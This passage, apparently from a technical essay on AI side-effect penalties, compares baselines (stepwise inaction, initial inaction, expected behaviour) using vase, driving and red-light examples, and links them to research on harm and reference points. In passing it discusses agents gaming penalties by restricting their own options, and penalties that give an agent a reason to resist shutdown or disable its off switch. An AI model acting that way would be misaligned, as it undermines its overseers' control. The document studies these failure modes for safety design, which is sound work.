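Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the episode, which amounts to a starting-state baseline. It had fewer side effects than the attainable-utility agent on the second and third tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it, but it earned less reward. On the last task, it moved erratically and usually earned no reward.

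Counting gains evidently didn't stop the attainable-utility agent from working, as it matched or beat the unpenalized agent's reward on three of the four tasks. It is unclear whether counting gains helped, because the experiment had no version that counted only losses and no off switch. The researchers also tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. The agent stopped moving when they raised the penalty weight far enough.

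The researchers were surprised that a single auxiliary reward worked well and that four or eight worked poorly. They suspected that wrecking a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so the damage can be detected using almost any one of them. They also noted that an agent could affect distant parts of the world without changing its own ability to achieve the auxiliary goal.

### Penalties since 2025

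No newer SafeLife test of attainable utility seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but later work has applied the idea in other settings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the absolute difference to scores from a group of overseers. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, rates of undesirable behavior stayed close to the limits the researchers had set. However, the formula still penalizes an action that an overseer scores well above the conservative default as much as one scored equally far below it.

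Other designs penalize only harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts a weighted harm rate from the outcome. Such a rule would not penalize a robot for clearing a road for other people. It would penalize the robot for disabling its off switch only if the designer had counted the loss of control as a harm.

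## Comparing one step at a time: comatose drivers, a red light and a winding road

The deviation measure determines which changes an agent is penalized for, and the baseline determines how often. The best-known way to stop a penalty from recurring is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the actual world with the one that would exist if the agent had skipped only its last action. This baseline works well in examples about vases but badly in examples about driving.

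### One penalty for each change

Krakovna and colleagues write this baseline as $s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state at step $t$ if the agent follows its own policy for the first $t-1$ steps and then does nothing on step $t$. Everything the agent changed earlier is already part of that state, so the agent is penalized for a change only on the step when it makes it.

In the earlier example of the vase on the conveyor belt, the reward is 50 and the penalty is $p$. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs $p$ for lifting the vase off and another $p$ if it puts the vase back, because each action changes whether the vase will break. It no longer incurs a penalty for the steps in between.

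| Baseline | Leave the vase safe | Put it back | Never touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | $50 - 17p$ | $50 - 3p$ | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | $50 - p$ | $50 - 2p$ | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, leaving the vase safe is the best choice at any $p$ below 50, and putting it back always brings a larger penalty, so there is no motive for offsetting. The baseline also removes the perpetual penalty, since a permanent gap of $d$ adds a penalty of $d$ once instead of adding up to $d/(1-\gamma)$.

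The vase experiments match this arithmetic. Every stepwise penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried kept the vase safe, and so did the stepwise agent that Turner and colleagues built. The two groups wrote their code separately, and *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes their results as similar on nearly every test, so a programming error is unlikely to explain them.

Turner and colleagues also had a more general reason to like the stepwise baseline. They saw each baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world in good order, and this one assumes that people keep adjusting things in response to the agent's actions. If a town grows up around a bridge that an AI built, the baseline already includes the bridge, so removing it would incur a penalty.

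### Projecting the effects forward

To catch delayed damage, the stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts, which project both worlds forward while the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues compare the two projections at a single later step, so damage after that step doesn't count. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps instead:

$$RV_x(\tilde{s}_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(\tilde{s}^{(t)}_{t+k}\right)$$

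Here $\tilde{s}_t$ is either the actual state or the baseline state, $\tilde{s}^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state it leads to after $k$ steps of doing nothing, and $V_x$ is the value of some goal $x$ from there. The penalty depends on the difference between the actual state's rollout value and the baseline state's.

Suppose the goal is to arrange flowers, which has value 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. If the vase breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt, the actual rollout value is $1 - \gamma^2$ and the baseline value is 1. The loss is $\gamma^2$, or 0.98 when $\gamma = 0.99$, and the robot is penalized by that amount immediately. On a longer belt, where the vase breaks after 100 steps, the loss is only 0.37.

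The projection assumes that the agent will never do anything again. Lindner and colleagues point out that in such a rollout, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. They argue for projecting the actual world with a different policy, perhaps the one the agent is really following.

### Comatose drivers

Shah criticized this baseline with his first driving example, before he used the empty road. In the baseline world, everybody else is unconscious at the wheel, so there are many accidents and an enormous traffic jam. Compared with that, the other drivers have a huge impact on you all the time simply by continuing to drive.

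The sign of the impact has changed. On the empty road, the baseline was better for you than the actual road, so ordinary traffic counted as a loss. Here the baseline is worse, so ordinary traffic counts as a gain. Suppose the jam is no worse than the one after Wednesday's crash, which made the 15-minute commute take 75 minutes. The recorded impact in minutes is then:

| Baseline | Day | Truncated difference | Absolute difference |
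|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road (5-minute trip) | Ordinary | 10 | 10 |
| Empty road (5-minute trip) | Crash | 70 | 70 |
| Comatose drivers (75-minute trip) | Ordinary | 0 | 60 |
| Comatose drivers (75-minute trip) | Crash | 0 | 0 |

With an absolute difference, the penalty is still perpetual and six times as large. It disappears on the one day when somebody crashes, because that day matches the baseline. Truncation removes the daily penalty, which it couldn't do on the empty road, but the crash now goes unpenalized too.

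This is a poor basis for a penalty. The earlier example treated the other drivers as a single agent that earned 20 for getting to work and another 5 for driving recklessly. The empty-road baseline made that agent drive carefully at an intermediate penalty weight. With the comatose baseline and a truncated difference, careful driving nets 20 and reckless driving nets 25. With an absolute difference, careful driving nets $20 - 60\beta$ and reckless driving still nets 25, so the agent drives recklessly in both cases, whatever the penalty weight $\beta$.

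Shah's traffic jam depends on how long the inaction lasts. A driver who does nothing for one second and then carries on will usually be fine. For the jam to form, the drivers have to stay unconscious in the baseline while they keep driving in the actual world, but the published rollouts continue the inaction in both worlds. If a car holds its lane for four seconds after the driver last touches the wheel, then steering now only delays the pile-up by a second, and normal driving has almost no impact. Lindner and colleagues suggest projecting the agent's own policy in the actual world, which would restore the comparison Shah had in mind.

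### The red light

Krakovna's own counterexample, from her July 2020 post, also involves a car, but here the agent is driving it. The agent earns a reward for getting from A to B along a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it holds its speed, so it keeps moving when the agent takes the noop action.

The agent starts at A, in state $s_0$, and accelerates into state $s_1$. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. If the agent does nothing in $s_1$, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian ($s_2$), then continues along the road ($s_3$). To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the agent has to stop ($s_4$) and then accelerate again ($s_5$).

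The stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts produces the following penalties:

- In $s_0$, the agent compares accelerating with staying parked. If it accelerates and then does nothing, the car hits the pedestrian, so the agent pays for the collision immediately. It pays even if it intends to brake.
- In $s_1$, the agent compares its next action with doing nothing. Running the light *is* doing nothing, so the penalty is 0.
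- If it stops instead, the pedestrian is unharmed in the actual projection and injured in the baseline. An absolute difference penalizes the agent for that change, while a truncated difference ignores it.

Suppose the deviation measure ignores the car's own position and counts the collision as 10. Reaching B gives a reward of 20, and the delay from stopping at the light subtracts 1. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car stays parked at A throughout, so an agent that hits the pedestrian is penalized 10 in $s_2$ and another 10 in $s_3$.

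| Baseline and rule | Run the light | Stop, then go | Stay at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, truncated | $20 - 10\beta$ | $19 - 10\beta$ | 0 |
| Stepwise, absolute | $20 - 10\beta$ | $19 - 20\beta$ | 0 |
| Initial inaction, either rule | $20 - 20\beta$ | 19 | 0 |

With either stepwise rule, the agent scores higher by running the light than by stopping, whatever the value of $\beta$. It stays at A when $\beta$ is above 2 and runs the pedestrian over when $\beta$ is below 2. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent stops at any $\beta$ above 0.05, because the pedestrian is unharmed in the world where the car never moved, and braking keeps her unharmed.

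In the comments, Stuart Armstrong, whose papers include *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested that the example shows the agent needs to know more about what things mean, such as that a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should determine how much each effect matters. Hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon, so it would get a larger penalty.

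She is right about this case. When the agent runs the light, the actual state is identical to the baseline state, so any sensible deviation measure gives a difference of 0. Weighting pedestrians more heavily would only raise the penalty for accelerating. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, doubted that counting lost options could reproduce how people value humans, pigeons and cats. Vika agreed that impact penalties would probably need some knowledge of those values eventually, but that knowledge wouldn't make this agent brake.

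### The winding road and the moving car

Doing nothing on a straight road is safe until something gets in the way, but a driver who does nothing at any point on a winding road will crash. The stepwise baseline would therefore not penalize an agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues raised this problem in the same paper that recommended the baseline.

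To see why, suppose we count two objects, the car and the cup of coffee, and a noop leads within one step to a crash that wrecks the car and spills the coffee.

| Action | Car | Coffee | Truncated difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer carefully | Intact | In the cup | 0 | 2 |
| Steer and spill the coffee | Intact | Spilled | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | Wrecked | Spilled | 0 | 0 |

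The truncated difference gives all three the same penalty, because none of them is worse than the crash. The absolute difference ranks them backwards, giving careful steering the largest penalty. Inaction rollouts don't restore the right order. If the agent steers around this bend and then does nothing, it crashes at the next one, so the coffee spills in every rollout and spilling it now barely affects the penalty.

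The same applies to anything else a crash would destroy. An agent that scratches the paint, breaks a window or frightens a passenger receives little or no penalty, because the baseline already includes something worse. Krakovna and colleagues suggested a baseline in which the car follows the road, but noted that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task.

Lindner and colleagues found that the initial inaction baseline can fail in the same way. If an agent takes over a car from a human driver, the car is already moving in the initial state. If the agent did nothing from then on, the car would crash shortly after the handover, so in the baseline it stays wrecked for the rest of the trip.

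This removes the advantage that initial inaction had at the red light. Suppose the human accelerates and hands over the controls in $s_1$. If the agent does nothing from then on, the car hits the pedestrian, so both baselines include the collision and neither gives the agent a reason to brake. If the penalty uses an absolute difference, an agent that brakes is also penalized at every later step because the car and the pedestrian are unharmed, just as it was penalized for the saved vase, and it could end those penalties by crashing.

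Lindner and colleagues want a baseline to represent a safe policy, in which the AI harms neither its environment nor itself. By contrast, Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a baseline should represent what happens by default "rather than a safe course of action". That suits an agent in a box much better than it suits a driver. Once the agent is driving, it is responsible for a crash caused by its inaction, and a baseline that filters out the crash ignores the harm the agent is there to prevent. For tasks that need continuous control, Lindner and colleagues consider a safe baseline an open problem that designers must solve before using impact penalties at all.

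### Time inconsistency

Armstrong also commented that Vika's post shows the stepwise penalty to be time-inconsistent, which means that the agent's preferences now differ from those it will have later. Such an agent may give up reward to restrict its own future choices, and its environment can exploit the inconsistency to take reward from it without giving anything in return.

In the red-light table, though, the agent prefers running the light in both $s_0$ and $s_1$, so its plan never changes. The inconsistency appears if the designer projects the actual world under the agent's own policy instead of under inaction, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. With a truncated difference and $\beta = 1$, a plan to stop no longer carries a penalty in $s_0$, because the projected car stops. That plan is worth 19 and a plan to run the light is worth 10, so the agent sets off intending to stop. In $s_1$,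 the penalty for accelerating is in the past. Running the light is worth 20 and stopping 19, so the agent runs it. In $s_0$, it would have given up as much as 9 in reward for a device that forced it to brake.

Armstrong's own example doesn't require changing the rollouts. A robot on a grid earns $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of $p$ the first time the robot stands on a red button. The robot's own reward doesn't depend on the red button, but the robot is penalized whenever it moves nearer to that button or farther from it, because the move changes how soon it could get there. Moving from $n$ steps away to $m$ steps away incurs a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$.

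The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps, passes within 3 steps of the red button and ends 7 steps from it, for a total penalty of $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$. A detour of 46 steps stays at least 7 steps from the red button but goes as far as 30 steps away, for a total penalty of $2p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, where $n$ is more than 30. It has to go south to reach the red button, so the soonest it could now get there is $n+3$ steps from the start. Blocking costs $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$, once. After that, walking around makes no difference to when the robot could reach the red button, so the direct route is free. With $\gamma = 0.8$, $r = 5$, $p = 1$ and $n = 40$, the results are:

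| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Detour | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block south, then direct route | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot limits what it can do to avoid a penalty for options it would never have used. It never planned to go south to the red button, so the block changes only what it could have done. A delivery car with this penalty might disable its own turn signals and steering to avoid a penalty over an exit it never intended to take.

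The effect depends on the discount factor, which Armstrong left unspecified. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $n$, the penalty is 0.28 for blocking and 0.08 for the direct route, so the robot takes the direct route. On this board, blocking stops reducing the penalty once $\gamma$ rises above roughly 0.9, though other boards would have other thresholds. The agents built by Turner and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.996$.

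A few days after Vika's post, Stuart_Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traced the robot's incentive to restrict itself to the deviation measure. The stepwise baseline isn't really at fault, because Armstrong showed that the same robot has this incentive under the starting-state and initial inaction baselines too. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so the agent can change the penalty by removing actions. If a penalty depends only on the previous and present states, and not on the set of available actions, it is just an ordinary reward function, and the agent gains nothing by limiting itself. A penalty based on other people's options might therefore avoid the problem, as long as the agent's own abilities don't affect those options.

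One commenter replied to Armstrong that attainable utility does give an ordinary reward function, and that the inconsistency arises only because his robot's block sits outside the environment. If the designer includes the block in the description of the state, the robot is consistent. Armstrong had reached the same conclusion in his follow-up, but it did little to reassure him. The robot no longer technically restricts its future self, but it puts its future self in a state where going south does nothing, and the penalty drops as before. Another commenter thought the behavior could sometimes be useful, for example if an agent accepted narrower abilities instead of gaining power in general.

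### Delayed effects or offsetting

Stopping at the red light is a form of offsetting. The agent accelerated, and by braking it undoes what it did. The stepwise baseline removes the reason to put the vase back on the belt, and the reason to brake goes with it. Vika describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. With a typical deviation measure, the three baselines lead to these choices:

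| Baseline | Red light | Saved vase | Sushi on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Stops | Leaves it safe | Takes it |
| Initial inaction | Stops | Puts it back | Leaves it alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Runs the light | Leaves it safe | Leaves it alone |

Krakovna changed her mind about which failure was worse. Her paper on stepwise relative reachability recommended the stepwise baseline, but her 2020 paper on future tasks recommended initial inaction, because of the shopper who has to open the front door. As soon as the stepwise agent opens the door, it is penalized for the vase that the wind would knock over, whether or not it then closes the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent goes to the shop and leaves the door open. In 2025, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still chose the stepwise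 baseline, partly because it guarantees no penalty for doing nothing, though that guarantee causes the problem at the red light.

An obvious fix is to count gains as negative penalties, so that preventing the damage cancels the earlier penalty. The driving agent would then receive a penalty of 10 for accelerating and −10 for braking. With $\beta = 1$, stopping would be worth 19 and running the light 10. But the sushi agent would also receive a negative penalty for taking a dish off the belt before the human could eat it. Both agents prevent something that was about to happen, and they differ only in that the driving agent had set it in motion.

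The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, so it can't distinguish the agent's effects from other people's. A car moving towards a red light is in the same state whether the agent or a human accelerated it. To give the agent a reason to undo its own effects and leave other people's alone, the baseline has to depend on some history, as the initial inaction baseline does by starting from the initial state.

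Krakovna proposes restarting the baseline at each task reward, which keeps only the history since the last reward. If the agent earns its reward on arrival at B, the baseline car stays parked at A for the whole trip, and the agent stops at the light. If the designer also gives the agent a point for every meter of progress, the baseline restarts while the car is moving, and the agent runs the light again.

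## Using expected behaviour as the baseline

Every baseline so far, apart from the starting state, depends on an agent that does nothing. Shah's own suggestion in the 2020 exchange was to compare the agent with one that does what people expected it to do. In Krakovna's formula for impact, the expected action $a_{\text{exp}}$ takes the place of the noop:

$$\text{Impact}(s, a) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[V(s, a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s, a_{\text{exp}})]\,\right|$$

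On the crowded bus, the expected-behaviour baseline gives the same answer as inaction, because you don't usually expect a particular passenger to step on your foot or take your wallet. On the road, the answers differ because you expect the other drivers to drive normally. Normal driving therefore has roughly zero impact, while a driver who passes out and causes an accident has a large one.

With the usual 15-minute commute, one crash a year and an absolute difference, the recorded impact in minutes is:

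| Baseline | Ordinary day | Day of the crash | 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road (5-minute trip) | 10 | 70 | 2,560 |
| Comatose drivers (75-minute trip) | 60 | 0 | 14,940 |
| Expected behaviour (15-minute trip) | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The expected-behaviour baseline also works well in a penalty here. The single agent earns 20 for getting to work and another 5 for driving recklessly. With this baseline, careful driving nets the full 20 and reckless driving nets $25 - 60\beta$, so the agent drives carefully whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.083, with no upper limit. With the empty road as the baseline, it stayed at home once $\beta$ passed 2.

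Normal driving has only roughly zero impact because a sensible expectation allows for accidents. If one working day in 250 brings a crash, the expected trip takes 15.24 minutes, so an ordinary trip is about 14 seconds shorter than expected. A truncated difference ignores this gain, but an absolute difference counts it on the other 249 days, for a total of nearly 60 minutes, as much as the crash itself. The daily penalty is far smaller than on the empty road, but it continues indefinitely.

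### Surprises from every source

Shah arrived at this baseline by the same reasoning that had led him to the *previous-state baseline*, which compares your prospects now with your prospects a moment ago. Both measure surprise, but the previous-state baseline counts surprises from every source. Suppose the crash on Wednesday adds 60 minutes to your trip and unforecast snow adds another 20. Under the previous-state baseline, the impact is 80 minutes. The expected-behaviour baseline compares two worlds that differ only in what the driver did. The snow falls in both, so the driver's impact is 60 minutes.

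The previous-state baseline also counts changes in predictions as impact. Suppose your satnav predicts a 15-minute trip, warns of a 10-minute delay, then withdraws the warning, and you arrive after 15 minutes. Your expected trip time rose by 10 minutes and then fell by 10, so an absolute difference records 20 minutes of impact and a truncated difference records 10, although you lost no time.

That isn't absurd as a description of feelings. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) models people whose wellbeing depends partly on recent changes in their beliefs about the future, and who suffer more from bad news than they enjoy good news. The false alarm would leave such a person slightly worse off. But a penalty that worked this way would give the satnav a reason to withhold warnings.

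Turner objected that the previous-state baseline makes an agent resist shutdown. The expected-behaviour baseline avoids this if the designers expect the agent to let them switch it off. The agent is then off in the baseline too, so complying incurs no penalty. If the agent resists, an absolute difference penalizes everything it gains by staying on.

### The right answer goes in first

The expected-behaviour baseline can also handle the cases that caused trouble for the inaction baseline. A designer who asks a robot to save a vase expects it to take the vase off the belt and leave it safe. She expects the robot to leave the sushi alone, the car to stop at the red light and the shopper to close the front door. In each case, the desired behaviour matches the baseline and incurs no penalty.

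Using expected behaviour as the baseline achieves less than it seems to, because the designer has supplied the right behaviour in advance. Much of the appeal of a noop baseline was that it didn't require the designer to decide what should happen to vases or sushi. A designer who could describe in detail what she expected in every situation could probably have written a better reward function.

The baseline doesn't encourage unexpected good actions either. Nobody expects the robot to spend a day clearing a fallen tree from the road, or the chemical plant to start capturing carbon dioxide, so a penalty based on the absolute difference still applies to both.

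The proposal also doesn't specify when the comparison begins. The designer could replace the agent's whole history with the expected one, or only its last action, so this baseline has initial and stepwise versions too. If the robot unexpectedly breaks a vase, the initial version still leads to a perpetual penalty.

### Can anyone say what was expected?

Krakovna raised three objections. The first was that Shah's baseline is also a counterfactual, because someone has to model how the world would have gone if everything had happened as expected. Shah accepted this, since he thought it was true of every baseline.

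Her second objection was that the baseline requires a lot of subjective, hard-to-obtain information from people. In the commute example, the measured loss depends on what each driver expected. A visitor who has only driven the route on a Sunday might expect the trip to take 8 minutes. On Monday you both spend 15 minutes in the same traffic, but the measure records a loss of 7 minutes for her and 0 for you. Averaging the two expectations would give a baseline of 11.5 minutes, which neither of you expected.

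Finally, a single person may not have a definite expectation. Krakovna wrote that when somebody's behaviour surprises her, she often thinks she should have predicted it from their past behaviour. If a colleague who is always late arrives late again, you might be both surprised and unsurprised. The impact of his lateness then depends on which reaction the designer records.

Krakovna acknowledged that these problems matter less if the baseline is only a source of intuitions about what feels impactful. Shah replied that this was his main point. He agreed that there was no clear way to implement the baseline in code, and that it relied on fuzzy concepts that don't always apply even when a human interprets them.

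### Default policies in place of the noop

A designer who can't measure people's expectations could write a policy that behaves roughly as people would expect, and use it in place of the noop. Researchers have suggested at least three such policies.

For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggested a baseline policy that follows the road. Suppose the deviation measure again counts the car and the cup of coffee. In this baseline, the car is intact and the coffee is in the cup. With either a truncated or an absolute difference, the penalty is 0 for steering carefully, 1 for spilling the coffee and 2 for crashing. This ranks the outcomes correctly, which the noop baseline couldn't do.

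The policy has to detect the road, and at a fork it also needs the destination, which is part of the task. At a red light, a car that only keeps to its lane hits the pedestrian, just as the noop car does, so the agent still has no reason to brake. The designer could add rules for traffic lights, pedestrians who cross elsewhere, and ambulances, but she would soon be writing the sort of list that impact penalties were supposed to replace.

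Lindner and colleagues suggest asking experts to design a policy they know is safe, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. The experts would need to know a safe response to every situation the agent might meet. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a standard for self-driving cars that shows how hard that is. When a situation needs the driver's attention, the car alerts the driver and allows 10 seconds for a response. If none comes, it flashes its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops. That is a sensible default on most roads, but it assumes that the car can safely wait 10 seconds.

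Krakovna had a more general reservation about such defaults. She told a commenter that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid.

In a comment under Vika's 2020 post on baselines, Turner proposed training the default policy instead of writing it. This "dumber" policy would stand in for inaction at each step and help to encode what should normally happen. The main agent would then improve on it in the reinforcement learning sense, by starting from the dumb policy's behaviour and looking for actions that do better.

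Turner didn't say how to train the dumb policy, and the training method affects which side effects are penalised. Suppose the designer trains it on the same reward as the main agent, which in the first example was a reward for crossing a room quickly. The dumb policy learns to walk through the vase. The baseline then contains a broken vase, so the main agent can break it without penalty. If the dumb policy learns by imitating people, it will probably walk around the vase, but the designer needs recordings of people in rooms much like this one, and the policy may still fail in rooms that none of them entered.

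### Harm compared with a default action

Research on harm has run into the same choice. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account of harm into a formula, but they don't assume that the alternative to an action is doing nothing. The user of the formula picks a default action or policy, $\bar{a}$, and the expected harm of the actual action $a$ is

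$$h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ U_{\bar{a}} - U_a\right)\right]$$

where $U_a$ is how well the person does after the actual action and $U_{\bar{a}}$ is how well the same person would have done after the default. This is a truncated difference with the default action in place of the noop. The formula makes the comparison for each possible case and only then takes the average.

The order matters in their main example, a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80%. But treatment 1 harms nobody, while half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so it harms 10% of all patients.

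Changing the default changes these results:

| Treatment given | Default | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | No treatment | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | No treatment | 10% |
| No treatment | Treatment 1 | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 0% |

The third row fits a doctor who fails to give treatment 1 when the guidelines require it. The 30% are the patients who die but would have lived with the treatment. In the fourth row, the doctor gives treatment 2, as the guidelines require. If the baseline is what people expected the doctor to do, nobody counts as harmed, even a patient who dies of an allergic reaction to the drug.

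Richens and colleagues consider that patient. They argue that a patient who asks whether the treatment harmed her wants to know about the treatment itself, regardless of what people expected of the doctor, so the right default is no treatment. They don't think any single default suits every question, and they leave the choice to the person asking.

### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues avoid the default action. They use a *default utility*, $d$, which is a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably count on. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

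- The outcome leaves the person below $d$.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They work through a case in which the 10-second standard fails. Bob's self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. Bob would need 10 seconds to take over, but the collision is 8 seconds away. His car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured both drivers much more severely. For Bob, no injury has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0. The default utility is 1, because people on highways can normally count on not being injured.

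Bob ends up at 0.5, so the first condition holds. The second is less obvious, because the swerve saved him from something worse. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets them change the action while holding fixed other things that actually happened. If they remove the swerve but hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary car, Bob is uninjured. The swerve therefore caused an injury rather than no injury, and the car harmed Bob.

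They add a third condition for what they call strict harm, which is that the alternative wouldn't have left the person even worse off. Doing nothing would have left Bob at 0, so the swerve wasn't strictly harmful, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have steered around the obstacle and back into his lane. If he is right, there was an alternative worth 1, and the swerve did strictly harm him. Their disagreement is about which actions were open to the car, which the definition doesn't settle.

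Bob's recorded loss depends on the comparison. With a truncated difference, the possibilities are:

| Comparison | Bob's utility in the comparison | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|
| The car does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The car hits the fence, as its maker intended | 0.5 | 0 |
| The car alerts Bob, and he is right about his driving | 1 | 0.5 |
| Default utility of no injury | 1 | 0.5 |

The last figure agrees with *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. *Quantifying Harm* takes the lower of the default utility and the alternative outcome's utility, then subtracts the actual outcome's utility.

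A default utility also deals with the empty road. If $d$ is the value of a 15-minute trip, ordinary traffic doesn't put you below $d$, so it doesn't harm you, even though the other drivers cause your trip to be slower than it would have been without them. The crash does harm you, because it puts you well below $d$.

Beckers and colleagues give a similar verdict in an example about golf clubs. Batman considers giving Robin a set of clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no claim to them, so Batman failed to benefit him but didn't harm him. If Robin were a caddy who had received new clubs from Batman at the start of every season, the default would be higher and keeping the clubs would harm him. Similarly, other people could have let you drive at 120 mph by staying at home, but you had no reason to count on that.

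Custom can set the default in the same way. Beckers and colleagues think that leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. *Quantifying Harm* sets the default at 0.2 where a 20% tip is customary, so a 15% tip causes a harm of 0.05 and a 25% tip causes none.

Because the default is a level of wellbeing, it doesn't have to match what anybody expected the agent to do. The patient with the allergic reaction ends up far below the level she could count on, so the treatment harmed her even though the doctor followed the guidelines. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage over using a default action, which by definition can do no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison, so an action that does no harm compared with itself may still do a lot of harm compared with something else.

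Richens and colleagues also give a counterexample. Bob has \$1. Alice steals some of it, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If Bob's default is \$1, he ends up no lower than his default, so under the rule the theft did no harm. To count the theft in full, you would have to raise the default by whatever Alice stole, which is hard to justify in advance. Used as an impact penalty, the rule would let a robot break vases freely as long as somebody else kept replacing them.

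Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and say that reasonable people can disagree about what it should be. A designer who adopts their account still has to decide what everyone affected by the agent can count on.

### Do people judge outcomes against expectations?

Shah's baseline is meant to predict what people would call impactful, so it matters whether people really do judge outcomes against what they expected. The best-known theory that says so comes from economics. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, write a person's utility as

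$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + n(c \mid r)$$

where $c$ is what the person gets and $r$ is the reference point. The first term is the ordinary value of having $c$. The second is the feeling of gain or loss from comparing $c$ with $r$, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Earlier work usually took the reference point to be the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin take it to be what the person believed, in the recent past, about what would happen. An employee who expected a salary of \$60,000 and gets \$50,000 therefore feels a loss, even if she has never earned so much before.

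In most earlier experiments, people probably expected the status quo to continue, so the results fitted both theories. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two. They paid students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones. Each student earned 20 cents per correct table and could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, the student chose one of two sealed envelopes, one for the accumulated earnings and the other for a fixed payment instead. The student opened the envelope only after stopping work.

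The fixed payment was 3 euros for one group of 60 students and 7 euros for another. The amount did not change what an extra table was worth, and both groups arrived with the same status quo. But the second group had reason to expect more money. If they stopped early and the envelope gave them their earnings, they would get less than the 7 euros they might have had.

| Result | Fixed payment of 3 euros | Fixed payment of 7 euros |
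|---|---|---|
| Average earnings on stopping | 7.37 euros | 9.22 euros |
| Stopped at exactly 3 euros | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly 7 euros | 3.3% | 16.7% |

Abeler and colleagues tested whether the students stopped at those amounts only because the instructions kept mentioning them. A third group of 60 students read about 3 euros just as often, but if they received it, it would be added to their earnings. Stopping at 3 euros couldn't help these students avoid a disappointment, and only 3.3% of them stopped there.

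The clustering is more convincing than the difference in average earnings. That difference was 1.85 euros, but the reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 3.65 euros, so the true effect could be very small. Most students, however, stopped at neither amount. Abeler and colleagues also described a continuing controversy over whether workers outside the laboratory, such as taxi drivers, aim for a daily income. So the experiment gives Shah's baseline some support over the status quo, though it concerned people's own pay and not what other people did to them.

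It also suggests that expectations can change quickly. The students didn't know the fixed payment until they had finished a practice round. If their reference point had been what they expected before they arrived, both groups should have behaved alike.

### When people expect harm

If the baseline is what people expect, an agent isn't penalised for harm that people expect. Suppose everybody speeds and everybody knows it. A driver who speeds is doing what people expect, so speeding counts as having no impact, no matter how many people it injures.

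Suppose people have come to expect reckless driving, and the crash that follows, from the single agent that drives all the other cars. The baseline trip then takes 75 minutes, as it did with the comatose drivers, so the agent again drives recklessly no matter how heavily the penalty is weighted.

The trouble comes partly from the two meanings of "expect". You can expect drivers to speed, meaning you predict they will, and still expect them to obey the limit, meaning you think they should. If the baseline uses the second meaning, speeding counts as impact again. But then the baseline describes what should happen, whereas Krakovna wanted it to describe what happens by default. Beckers and colleagues can accept the second meaning, since their default may depend on what a person is entitled to.

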